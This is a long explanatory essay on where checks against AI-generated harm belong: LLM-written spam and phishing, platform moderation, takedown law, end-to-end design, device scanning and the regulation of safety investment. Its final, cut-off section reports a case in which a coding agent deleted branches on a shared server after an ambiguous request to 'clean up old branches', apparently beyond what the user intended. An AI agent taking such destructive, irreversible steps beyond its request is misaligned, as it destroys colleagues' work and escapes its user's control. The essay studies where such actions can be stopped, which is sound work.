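Language models let spammers produce fluent text in any quantity. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025) measures how many spammers were using them, based on hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda.

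Nobody can be sure whether a person or a model wrote a particular email. To partly solve this problem, the team used spam sent before ChatGPT became public in November 2022, almost all of which was written by people. If a detector labelled one of those emails as AI-written, it was almost certainly wrong, so the team could estimate how often each detector made that mistake. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with various models.

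All three of the team's detection methods showed a steady rise in model-written spam and scam email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise method, the team estimated that by April 2025 models wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a scammer typically impersonates a colleague or supplier to get an employee to send money.

The sample contains only mail that Barracuda detected, so it can't show how much AI-written mail got past the filters. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but conveyed about the same urgency. Some seemed to be reworded versions of one message, perhaps to test which wording worked best. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao told Wang (2025) that attackers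 were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had kept the same strategies.

Better writing doesn't help an email pass the checks on its sender, because none of them evaluates the wording. SPF checks a machine against a list, DKIM verifies a signature, and DMARC compares domain names. A reputation system looks at what the machine or domain has sent before. A spammer can have a model reword an email a thousand times, but if every version comes from the same domain, they share its reputation. Filters that look for exact copies are less effective against this variation. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes malicious files that do the same thing but each have a unique digital fingerprint, which makes lists of known files less useful.

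Sender checks help less when the sender has no bad history. Researchers at Teesside University tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, an early model by today's standards. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. The test was small, but Gmail's result is far below Google's 99.9% figure. That figure includes huge campaigns that many users report, while 63 test emails give a filter few complaints to learn from.

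### Why this suited email

Email had a chokepoint at the receiving end. Gmail alone had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024, so a business that wanted to reach its customers could hardly ignore Google's rules. Receiving providers also have a direct reason to filter well, because their own users see the spam that gets through.

The spam folder makes many mistakes reversible, because a provider can set aside a suspicious message without destroying it and the user can recover it later. This works only if users check the folder, and Graham noticed that a better filter can make a false positive more dangerous because users stop checking. Disputes over wrongly filtered mail show that the folder isn't always enough.

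Users also continually correct the filter. When someone marks a message as spam or moves one back to the inbox, the provider learns whether the recipient wanted it. According to Wen, Google's new language model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google could before. This feedback is incomplete because people who believe a scam don't report it.

### Where the checks fail

Forwarding can make legitimate mail fail SPF and DKIM checks. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer whose alumni address forwards mail to another mailbox. The final server receives the message from the university's machine, which isn't on the bank's SPF list, so SPF will usually fail. A DKIM signature generally survives simple forwarding. Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often add a footer or change the subject line, which can invalidate the signature as well. If the receiving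 server then rejects the message, the list's software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and remove it.

The standard therefore forbids receivers to reject mail solely because of a domain's policy. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take precautions for forwarded mail and that their own advice is unlikely to change this. Most mailing lists now replace the author's address in the "From" line with one of their own. Engineers have spent a decade working on better solutions, including a protocol called ARC that records the results of earlier checks as a message moves between servers. Google requires ARC information on forwarded mail, but the protocol isn't widely used.

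A compromised account causes the opposite problem, because sender checks can pass when they shouldn't. Its mail can come from an authorised machine with a valid signature and a good reputation. Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025 attackers used a small business's real email account to send messages that looked like file-sharing notices and aimed to steal passwords. Microsoft still detected the campaign, but had to rely on evidence other than the sender's identity.

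Targeted fraud contains even less for a filter to detect. Business email compromise often has no link or attachment, only a polite request for a reply or a routine payment. Such conversational attacks made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Models have also made it easier to tailor a message to its recipient. In a test with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* found that 54% clicked on a link in fully automated personalised emails. The share was the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% in the control group.

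A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people. Personalised AI-written messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. The danger came from the personal details. A scammer can collect these from the web and use them in a single email, before the provider has any complaints to learn from.

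## The case for checking on platforms that distribute content

Social networks, streaming services and online archives, like a mail server that accepts messages from everyone, receive each upload whether it was made with a hosted chatbot, an image model on someone's own computer or ordinary photo-editing software. The operators described in OpenAI's threat reports sometimes used several AI models, but they still had to post the results somewhere.

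Platforms also see how accounts behave over time. A moderator can learn very little from a single post praising a politician. But if 300 accounts, all opened last week, publish the same post within a minute, one operation is probably running them.

A platform also has more options than a model, which mostly either answers or refuses. The platform can label a post, leave it out of recommendations, stop paying its author, slow the account down or delete the post. The milder measures suit doubtful cases because they are easy to reverse.

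### Matching known images

Suppose a woman reports a fake intimate image of herself and the platform deletes it. Other users may have saved copies and could repost them. To catch those copies, the platform can keep a fingerprint of the image, called a hash, and compare every later upload with it.

The simplest kind of hash changes completely when one pixel changes, so it can't match a resized copy to the original. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it records roughly what the picture looks like. One basic version shrinks the picture to a grey grid, nine squares wide and eight high. It then compares each square with the one before it in the row, writing 1 if the square is brighter and 0 if it isn't.

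If the first five squares in a row have brightness values of 40, 62, 90, 85 and 120, the digits are 1, 1, 0, 1. Brightening the whole picture by 20 leaves the digits the same. Eight rows of eight comparisons give a fingerprint of 64 digits. Two unrelated pictures will differ in about half of them, while a compressed or slightly recoloured copy may differ from the original in only a few.

The platform has to choose how many differences to allow. If it allows ten, it will catch more altered copies than if it allows three, but it will also match more innocent pictures.

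Meta's head of women's safety told the news site Indicator that the company uses hashing, which matches images by their digital fingerprints, to remove copies of known intimate images of adults and stop people from sharing new copies. This lets one report prevent many later uploads. But a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so the first upload goes through. Another generated picture of the same woman in a different pose will usually have a very different fingerprint.

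### Classifiers and user reports

A classifier can assess an image that nobody has reported, because it has learned general features from many examples. But it can't detect whether the person shown consented, so a platform that allows pornography depends on user reports to identify nonconsensual images.

Classifiers do better when what they look for leaves traces in the file. The French music service Deezer uses one to find songs that are entirely AI-generated. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of listeners who heard two AI-generated songs and one real one couldn't tell which were AI-generated.

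Deezer's classifier looks for signatures that music generators leave in the sound. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the tool could detect songs from only some generators, so people could get around it. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer can now add almost any similar generator to the tool once it has examples of that generator's output, and has made progress on detecting songs without such examples. Songs from a new generator may still go undetected at first.

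### Limiting reach at Deezer

Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in August 2025. The figure was almost 75,000 in April 2026, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and nearly 90,000 in October. On peak days, these tracks now make up more than half of all uploads.

Deezer labels AI-generated tracks rather than deleting them. It keeps them out of its playlists and automatic recommendations, but users can still find them by searching. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations. Before the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that also hides AI music from search results.

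AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters upload tracks and arrange fake plays, often through automated accounts, to collect royalties. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalty payments. If the 85% figure still holds, real listening to AI tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams.

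The fraud figure is good evidence for checking on platforms. A song made for fraud can sound exactly like one made for fun. The company whose software generated the song never sees who plays it, but Deezer can see both the track and the suspicious listening.

The 1–3% figure is weaker evidence that keeping tracks out of recommendations works, because new uploads compete with decades of older music and most new songs by people also get few plays. Deezer reported the same range in April and October, while daily uploads of AI tracks grew by about a fifth, but the figure could have risen a lot and stayed within that range. A comparison with a service that recommends these tracks would be more convincing.

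Deezer's approach also limits the damage from mistakes. If human musicians uploaded half of a day's 180,000 tracks, a 1% false positive rate would mislabel 900 of their tracks. Those musicians would lose recommendations, making it harder to build an audience, but their songs would stay available while they complained.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

A platform can also limit volume without judging content. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before journal review, has limited each person to two new submissions a month.

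*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and arXiv's volunteer moderators restricted people who were well above it. AI tools have made that limit hard to identify. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

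The cap didn't reduce the total number of new papers in its first month. arXiv received about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years.

One reason may be that the cap affects only the most prolific submitters. If thousands of people go from one paper every few months to one a month, the total rises without anyone breaking the rule. The blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Members of a large collaboration can therefore take turns submitting.

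One month is too short to judge the policy, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation, so the number of support tickets may be a better measure of success than the number of papers. The cap takes little effort to enforce and doesn't require anyone to prove that AI wrote a paper, but it treats a careful scientist with three good papers the same as someone submitting three bad ones.

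### The 48-hour duty in the United States

Deezer and arXiv chose their own rules, but the US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. Platforms must also "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove" duplicates, according to the Act's text as quoted in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*. The duty covers websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for users' content, and a violation can cost $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

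The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law and describes the duplicates as "known identical copies" (FTC, 2026). Read literally, that phrase might exclude cropped or recoloured copies, even though a perceptual hash could catch many of them.

An experiment on X from before the deadline suggests why legal pressure matters. In 2024, researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people. They reported half under X's rules on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations, which US law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright, Techopedia reports. It acted far more slowly on the nudity reports, according to the University of Michigan's account of the study by Hindi (2026). The test was small and covered one platform, but X was evidently able to remove such images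 quickly when it had a legal reason to.

The FTC began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026, after sending written reminders to 15 large companies. Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May, it had found a way to report a fake intimate image on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account, which a victim may not have.

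The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 nudifier companies, objecting that they gave victims no way to request removal of images on their sites. The letters contained no order to stop offering the tools, which illustrates the limits of a law about distribution.

In September, the FTC was still asking people to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images. In the first sentencing under the Act, also in September, James Strahler received 15 years in prison, Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His crimes involved real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is little guide to the penalty for posting an image alone.

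It is hard to tell how well platforms are complying. Techdirt urged them to publish figures on removals under the Act. In Axios's *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), campaigners said that platforms reveal too little about how they decide what to remove, and that strong enforcement may require court cases. Others worry more about platforms removing lawful posts to avoid fines.

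### Who appears on deepfake sites

A removal duty helps most on platforms that intend to obey it. To see what is on the other sites, Shultz (2026) looked for national politicians on websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published the brief, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, in September.

Between 16 and 20 July, Shultz searched 160 domains for the names of 5,872 members of the national parliaments of all 27 EU countries. The searches used Google's index, so Shultz didn't download any images or contact the sites. As a test, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Seven happened to match the names of real adult performers, and the other 93 produced nothing.

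The search linked 138 women (about one in 14) and nine men (about one in 500) to the sites. After adjusting for age, seniority, politics and other factors, Shultz estimates that women's odds of exposure were 33 times those of men. Women who were ministers or party leaders faced a higher risk than other women in parliament.

Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that 38 of the 147 politicians had a fake image live online. Many others appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a nudifier. Such a page might contain nothing that a takedown request for an intimate image would cover, yet it puts visitors a few clicks away from making such an image. The study may miss a lot, since Google doesn't index private chats or many closed forums.

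Politicians in countries with a specific law against deepfakes were no less exposed than those elsewhere. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement rather than to the laws themselves. That is plausible, but data from a single point in time can't separate the two explanations, and some countries may have passed laws because they already had a bigger problem.

Shutting down a site didn't remove every trace of it either. More than a month after authorities seized one large deepfake domain, Shultz found 47 records from it in Google's index. The images were no longer there, and Tech Times UK notes that the researchers couldn't find the records through an ordinary Google search. The records still connected people's names to the site but did much less harm than the images would have.

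In a more encouraging seizure from the same study, the Manhattan District Attorney's office took control of eight of the domains Shultz had searched, which ended the exposure of 19 politicians shortly before publication. Action against a distributor can therefore help many people at once, even when the distributor would have ignored a removal request.

### Where users go when a site closes

One concern with checking on platforms is that users may move to other platforms. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images, closed because a service provider had cut it off.

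The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate how many deepfake posts each site would have had without these events, they used a weighted average of other kinds of pornography on the same site, which had closely tracked the deepfake section before the vote. They then measured how far the deepfake section departed from that average.

On one unnamed site, the deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than expected. On 4chan, a forum with little moderation, a board for sexual requests gained about 3,294 more a week than expected. The researchers read 1,000 posts that opened threads on that board, and 86% asked for a fake sexual image of someone. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by about 103 a week, but posts labelled as fakes or celebrities showed no clear change.

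The study doesn't prove that the vote or the closure caused the increases. Posting on the first site began to rise in March, before either event and around the time that new British rules took effect. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days in April. But the figures make it unlikely that the events deterred many people from using these three sites.

They also don't test the 48-hour duty, because the data ends almost eight months before platforms had to comply. The researchers found no evidence that the three sites were removing images at the time. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make such images, concludes that platforms need to act, but that this won't be enough unless different providers coordinate. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes.

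### How much of the harm comes from reach

Shultz argues that removal can't address harm that begins before content is posted, often with tools people have downloaded to their own computers. This is a serious objection to relying on platforms alone, especially for intimate images, where making the picture is already a violation.

Supporters of platform checks can reply that a fake does much more harm in the feeds of millions of people than on an obscure forum. Small sites also rely on larger services for visitors. Google, for example, lets people request the removal of search results that falsely show them in a sexual act, which can make an image harder to find even if the site hosting it ignores complaints.

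The case for checking on platforms is strongest for content that needs a large audience to work. Propaganda can't persuade people if nobody reads it, and a fake song earns its uploader nothing if the streaming service rejects the fake plays. The case is also fairly strong for fakes of politicians and celebrities, which attract strangers searching for those names.

The case for checking on platforms is weaker for private individuals. The requests on 4chan mostly concerned people such as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates. A fake that reaches thirty people at the victim's school can do severe damage without becoming popular. Indicator notes that many of these images circulate in private groups, through disappearing messages that the victim can't see and so can't report.

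## The case for checking at the point of use

When a fake image circulates in a private group, no moderator sees it, so only software on the members' phones could check it. Some engineers favour checking at the receiving end even when an intermediary could do it. Their reasoning comes from the early 1980s, when network designers had to decide whether the network or the computers attached to it should guard against errors.

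### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider how to move a file from computer A to computer B without damaging it. A program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where another program reassembles the file and writes it to disk.

The file can be damaged at any step. A's disk may return the wrong data, software on either machine may miscopy it, and a processor or memory chip may briefly malfunction. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash halfway through. A designer could reinforce each step, but that would require every program to be correct, including those written by other people.

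Saltzer and his co-authors prefer a single check at the end. Along with the file, A stores a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents change. After B writes the file to disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, A sends the file again.

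Suppose the network's owner spends a lot of money to make the network perfectly reliable. That removes one threat, but either computer could still damage the file, so the program still needs its final check. That check would also have caught the network's errors, so the perfect network reduces the number of repeat transfers without making the result more certain.

Programmers at MIT assumed that their files were safe in transit because their network verified packets on each hop between gateways, the machines that linked one local network to another. But those checks didn't cover data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million it handled, and over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files by hand with old printouts.

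Saltzer and colleagues allow partial checks lower down to save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time, but a file of 1,000 packets does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. Resending the whole file after every failure would be impractical, so it makes sense for the network to catch most losses itself, though it doesn't have to catch all of them.

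A spam filter fits this pattern fairly well. In the NCSC's invoice case, the filter stopped most of the malicious emails. That made the final checks by staff and their devices manageable, but the company still needed those checks.

The comparison has limits, because the errors in the file-transfer example are accidental, whereas a scammer may look for the most gullible employee. An employee looking at an invoice also has to make a judgement, while a checksum gives a nearly certain answer. And A can easily fix a damaged file by resending it, but a company can't undo a payment that way. These differences make it risky to rely on the final check alone, even where it is indispensable.

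### Who is responsible, and whom they trust

About 20 years later, the engineer Tim Moors revisited the argument in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*. Moors concludes that the right place for a function depends on who is responsible for it and how far that party can trust the others.

Most programs skip the full check that Saltzer and his co-authors recommend. They rely on a check by the computer's networking software, which can't detect an error that occurs later, when the file is written to disk. Moors explains that programmers trust their own computers not to corrupt data and see little benefit in the extra work.

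A check may also belong away from the ends when the ends can't be trusted. Armed forces often want to use ordinary commercial computers but can't be sure they won't leak secrets. They can encrypt everything on the communication link so that secrecy doesn't depend on the computers. Saltzer and his co-authors also accept this use of network encryption, to guard against a user or program that deliberately sends out confidential data.

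Moors's main counterexample is congestion. When computers send more traffic than a network can carry, everyone's connection gets worse. The internet mostly relies on the sending computers to detect congestion and slow down. Moors calls it naive to expect them to do this for other users' benefit, and argues that the network should control congestion itself.

The same reasoning applies to harmful content. A company that would lose money to a fake invoice has a strong reason to check invoices carefully, but someone who asked for a fake nude of a classmate has no reason to install a filter that would block it.

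### Why a model can't judge its own misuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known AI version of this argument in 2024, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the argument weaker for accidents and prompt injection.

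The first example is phishing. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open a link, and any colleague could have sent the same text. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write all such emails would also have to refuse a lot of ordinary office work and marketing.

They argue that a would-be biological attacker's hardest tasks are obtaining materials, growing cells in a laboratory without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask a model are about general biology. A model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering to be certain of never helping an attacker.

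That last claim sets a very high standard. A provider can use classifiers like Anthropic's to make misuse considerably harder without turning away every biologist, and a check can be worth having even if it can't guarantee safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training and testing models is useful as long as people don't rely on it alone.

The phishing example is stronger because the missing information is outside the conversation. Even a much more capable model can't inspect a web page that the scammer hasn't shown it.

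Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Most of these tools work in transit, on a mail server, so the essay supports checking outside the model more strongly than checking on the recipient's device. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that providers of hosted models have an advantage because they can review an account's history after the event. A reviewer who can see hundreds of requests has far more evidence than a filter judging one.

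The essay makes exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It originally included intimate images of adults in this group, but dropped them after a reader objected. These images are a good example of the general rule, because a model can't judge consent. The essay still treats refusing all nudes as a reasonable policy for a model, because losing harmless nudes matters much less than losing harmless emails.

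They also concede that defences outside the model place a burden on everyone else. For instance, now that any photograph might be fake, everyone has to change how they judge whether a picture is real. In their view, developers should bear some of that burden, but the law has no way to make them do so.

### From safety in use to rules on use

The IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* (2026) turns this into a proposal for lawmakers. According to AI-Radar's summary, it argues that licences and limits on open weights will fail because anyone can copy a released model at almost no cost, so the rules would burden only the companies that obey them. The essay proposes sorting uses of AI by risk and imposing stricter duties on riskier uses. The duties for a general consumer chatbot would be relatively light, such as transparency.

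A related essay in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator certifying a system before release would have to anticipate every tool the system might use, including tools that don't exist yet. The essay proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the way governments regulate driving and medicine.

A rule on use doesn't necessarily produce a check at the point of use. A hospital with a legal duty to use AI safely might add a human reviewer, or it might just buy a better model. The proposal is about who is responsible for the outcome. It makes most sense when the user is an identifiable organisation with a licence or a reputation to lose. An anonymous person who downloads a model to make fake nude images of a neighbour may well ignore the rule, having already ignored another law.

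Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on models and rules on uses may each miss the most distinctive risks of the most advanced AI. It says the law should regulate the large companies developing that AI, much as it regulates banks and insurers. A bank's supervisor can examine how the whole company manages risk without waiting for a particular product to cause harm.

A broader version of the point-of-use position covers society as a whole. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that many efforts to manage AI risk try to change which capabilities developers build and release, and calls for more work on society's ability to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further and call for a broad set of defences with resilience, "the most neglected component today", at the centre. This is partly because they expect highly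 capable models to remain widely available, so defences can't depend on keeping them away from everyone who might misuse them.

Their essay announces a new research organisation and sets out its agenda, so it offers little evidence that resilience works better than controls on models. Resilience also covers very different measures. Updating a company's computers is cheap and protects against malware from any source, while teaching a whole population to doubt photographs is slow and has drawbacks.

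### Filters that people choose

For ordinary content, a check at the point of use is usually a filter on someone's own account or device. Paul Graham's spam filter, for example, learned from his mail and followed his decisions. More recently, the social network Bluesky has let users subscribe to labelling services run by other people and choose whether to hide, blur or show posts with a given label. Two people can therefore see the same feed differently without having to agree on what the platform should delete.

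Apple's Communication Safety feature, introduced in the United States in December 2021, uses a classifier on a child's device to detect nudity in pictures the child receives or is about to send. If it finds any, it blurs the picture and offers advice. Apple doesn't receive the picture. Apple later added an optional nudity warning for adults.

These filters can make some mistakes without doing much harm. If the phone wrongly blurs a holiday photograph, the user can tap to see it, and nobody sends a report to the police. The user also has information no platform has, such as whether they asked for the picture.

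Children are a more complicated case because a parent usually controls the settings. Apple planned to alert the parents of children under 13 who viewed or sent a flagged picture. Critics warned that this could endanger children in abusive homes, and Apple dropped the alerts before launch. With the alerts, the same classifier would have been used to report children's activity to their parents, not just to warn the children.

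### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021, Apple announced a very different check for iPhones in the United States. Just before uploading a photograph to Apple's iCloud storage service, the phone would compare it with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images, supplied by child protection organisations. Apple's staff could look at the matching pictures only after about 30 matches. If they confirmed the content, they could report the user to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material.

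Apple presented this as better for privacy than searching everyone's photographs on its servers. It would learn nothing about users below the threshold, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. A high threshold does make accidental reports very unlikely, because a user would need many false matches to be reported.

Security researchers were more worried about deliberate abuse. Within weeks, some had extracted a version of the matching software from Apple devices and produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such pairs.

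The objection about control was harder to answer. The phone compares numbers without identifying what the pictures show. A government could demand that political images be added to the list, and the same software would find those too. Apple promised to refuse, and said it would accept only fingerprints that came from organisations in at least two countries. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security experts argued that such safeguards depend on policy, which governments can change. They also warned that scanning on devices would give criminals and hostile states a new target, and might do little to stop determined offenders.

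Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, but kept the nudity warnings. It later accepted much of the critics' reasoning, saying that scanning people's private cloud storage would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance.

Both systems inspected pictures on the phone, so the location of the software can't explain why Apple kept one and dropped the other. The nudity warning advises the phone's user, whereas the photograph scanner would have reported the user to someone else, based on a list the user couldn't inspect. In Moors's terms, Apple wanted the owner's device to do a job for a party that didn't trust the owner. This may be justified for a crime as serious as child abuse, but the end-to-end argument doesn't support it, because that argument is based on the needs of the people at the ends.

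### The European Union's message-scanning rules

The EU has had the same dispute for years. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse material, including new images, and attempts to groom children. The proposal covered services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Such a service could hardly obey an order without scanning messages on those devices, before encryption or after decryption.

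In November 2023, the European Parliament said the law should exempt encrypted messages and limit scanning orders to specific suspects or groups. The governments of the member states agreed on a position only in November 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning and proposed to let services continue scanning voluntarily. A temporary exemption from EU privacy law already allowed this, but it was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the governments wanted to make it permanent.

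Voluntary scanning is the company's choice, and users have no more say in it than they would under a government order, except that they may be able to switch to another messaging service. A scanner can detect known images by comparing fingerprints, but detecting new images and grooming requires a classifier to interpret private pictures and conversations, where an innocent family photograph or a teenager's joke can look suspicious.

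### When the victim isn't the viewer

A nudity filter can protect a child from an unwanted picture and may persuade a child not to send one. It does very little for a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body, because she neither sends nor receives the image. If thirty people at her school share it, the filter could help her only if it were active on their phones, and even then any of them could tap through the warning.

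This resembles Moors's congestion problem, because the people who control the ends don't suffer the harm. Better software wouldn't solve it, because even if a perfect classifier could identify a fake picture, the viewer may already have known it was fake and wanted it anyway.

Compulsory scanning on every phone could stop some copies, but it would bring the surveillance that Apple's critics feared. Phones would also struggle, as platforms do, to recognise new fakes and judge consent. Narayanan and Kapoor's position reflects this difficulty. Although they generally prefer defences outside the model, they consider the added risk from open models substantial for fake intimate images and accept blanket refusals by the model.

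Phishing is the opposite case, because the person who reads the email, or their employer, usually bears the loss. Many other harms fall in between. An employee who opens an infected file may expose customers' data, and the customers have no control over the employee's computer. The company then needs outside pressure, such as liability, to protect customers' data as carefully as it would protect its own.

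### When a weak downstream rule backfires

Legal pressure on the companies closest to the user can unexpectedly affect the companies that supply their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a firm that adapts it for a particular market, such as medicine.

The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. The second firm can then add more safety but can't remove any. Safety costs both firms money, and each additional unit costs more than the last. The firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm, and both firms know the rules in advance. If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything.

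The simplest version needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

- Developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's contribution)²
- Second firm's profit = ½ × final safety − (second firm's contribution)²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, because any more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

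Now the regulator requires the second firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50. The developer can then contribute nothing and leave the second firm to supply the whole 0.49. The second firm spends 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, more than its previous 0.1875. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

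The loss can be larger. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. The table applies the formulas from Laufer and colleagues to several rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Second firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second firm's profit |
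|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Second firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Second firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, second firm must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on only the second firm makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit. Suitable rules on both firms make the product just as safe, and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Neither would have made the necessary safety investment alone, because each could gain by leaving the work to the other, but the rules let each firm rely on the other's contribution.

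In the full model, the firms divide their money between safety and performance. Laufer and his co-authors prove that some weak rule on the second firm will backfire whenever costs follow this general pattern and each firm would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. Simulations show that letting the firms renegotiate their shares of the revenue doesn't reliably prevent this.

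In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the effect to a law that requires restaurants to inspect all their ingredients but requires nothing of their suppliers, who may then become careless. He stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

This result depends on the model's assumption that customers pay extra for safety. If they didn't, the firms wouldn't invest in safety without regulation, so a weak rule couldn't reduce their investment. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. In practice, a company that makes medical software can test its product on clinical notes, but it can't easily find faults in the developer's AI model. If the developer cut back on safety, it could leave a gap that the software company couldn't fill, even if that company met its own legal minimum.

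The backfiring depends on there being a legal minimum. Without one, the second firm in the simple version adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so the developer gains nothing by slacking. A company that chooses to install a good filter therefore doesn't create the problem, but a law that puts duties only on the users of AI might. A regulator would struggle to tell in advance whether it will, because whether a minimum is weak depends on how much safety firms would have reached without it.

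## Where an AI agent's action can be stopped

When an AI agent works on a company's systems, the company can stop a harmful action at several points before it changes anything. The model proposes a tool call, the harness passes it on, the sandbox or network allows it, and the target system accepts it.

A case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log shows what each of these can contribute. A user asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and programmers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

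### Four places to stop the deletion

When the model proposes the deletion, it has the most context, including the user's words, the files it has read and its own plan. Refusal training can teach it to decline a destructive step or ask first. But the model may not have looked up who owns a branch. It has also already misread the request, and it may repeat that mistake when it checks its own work.

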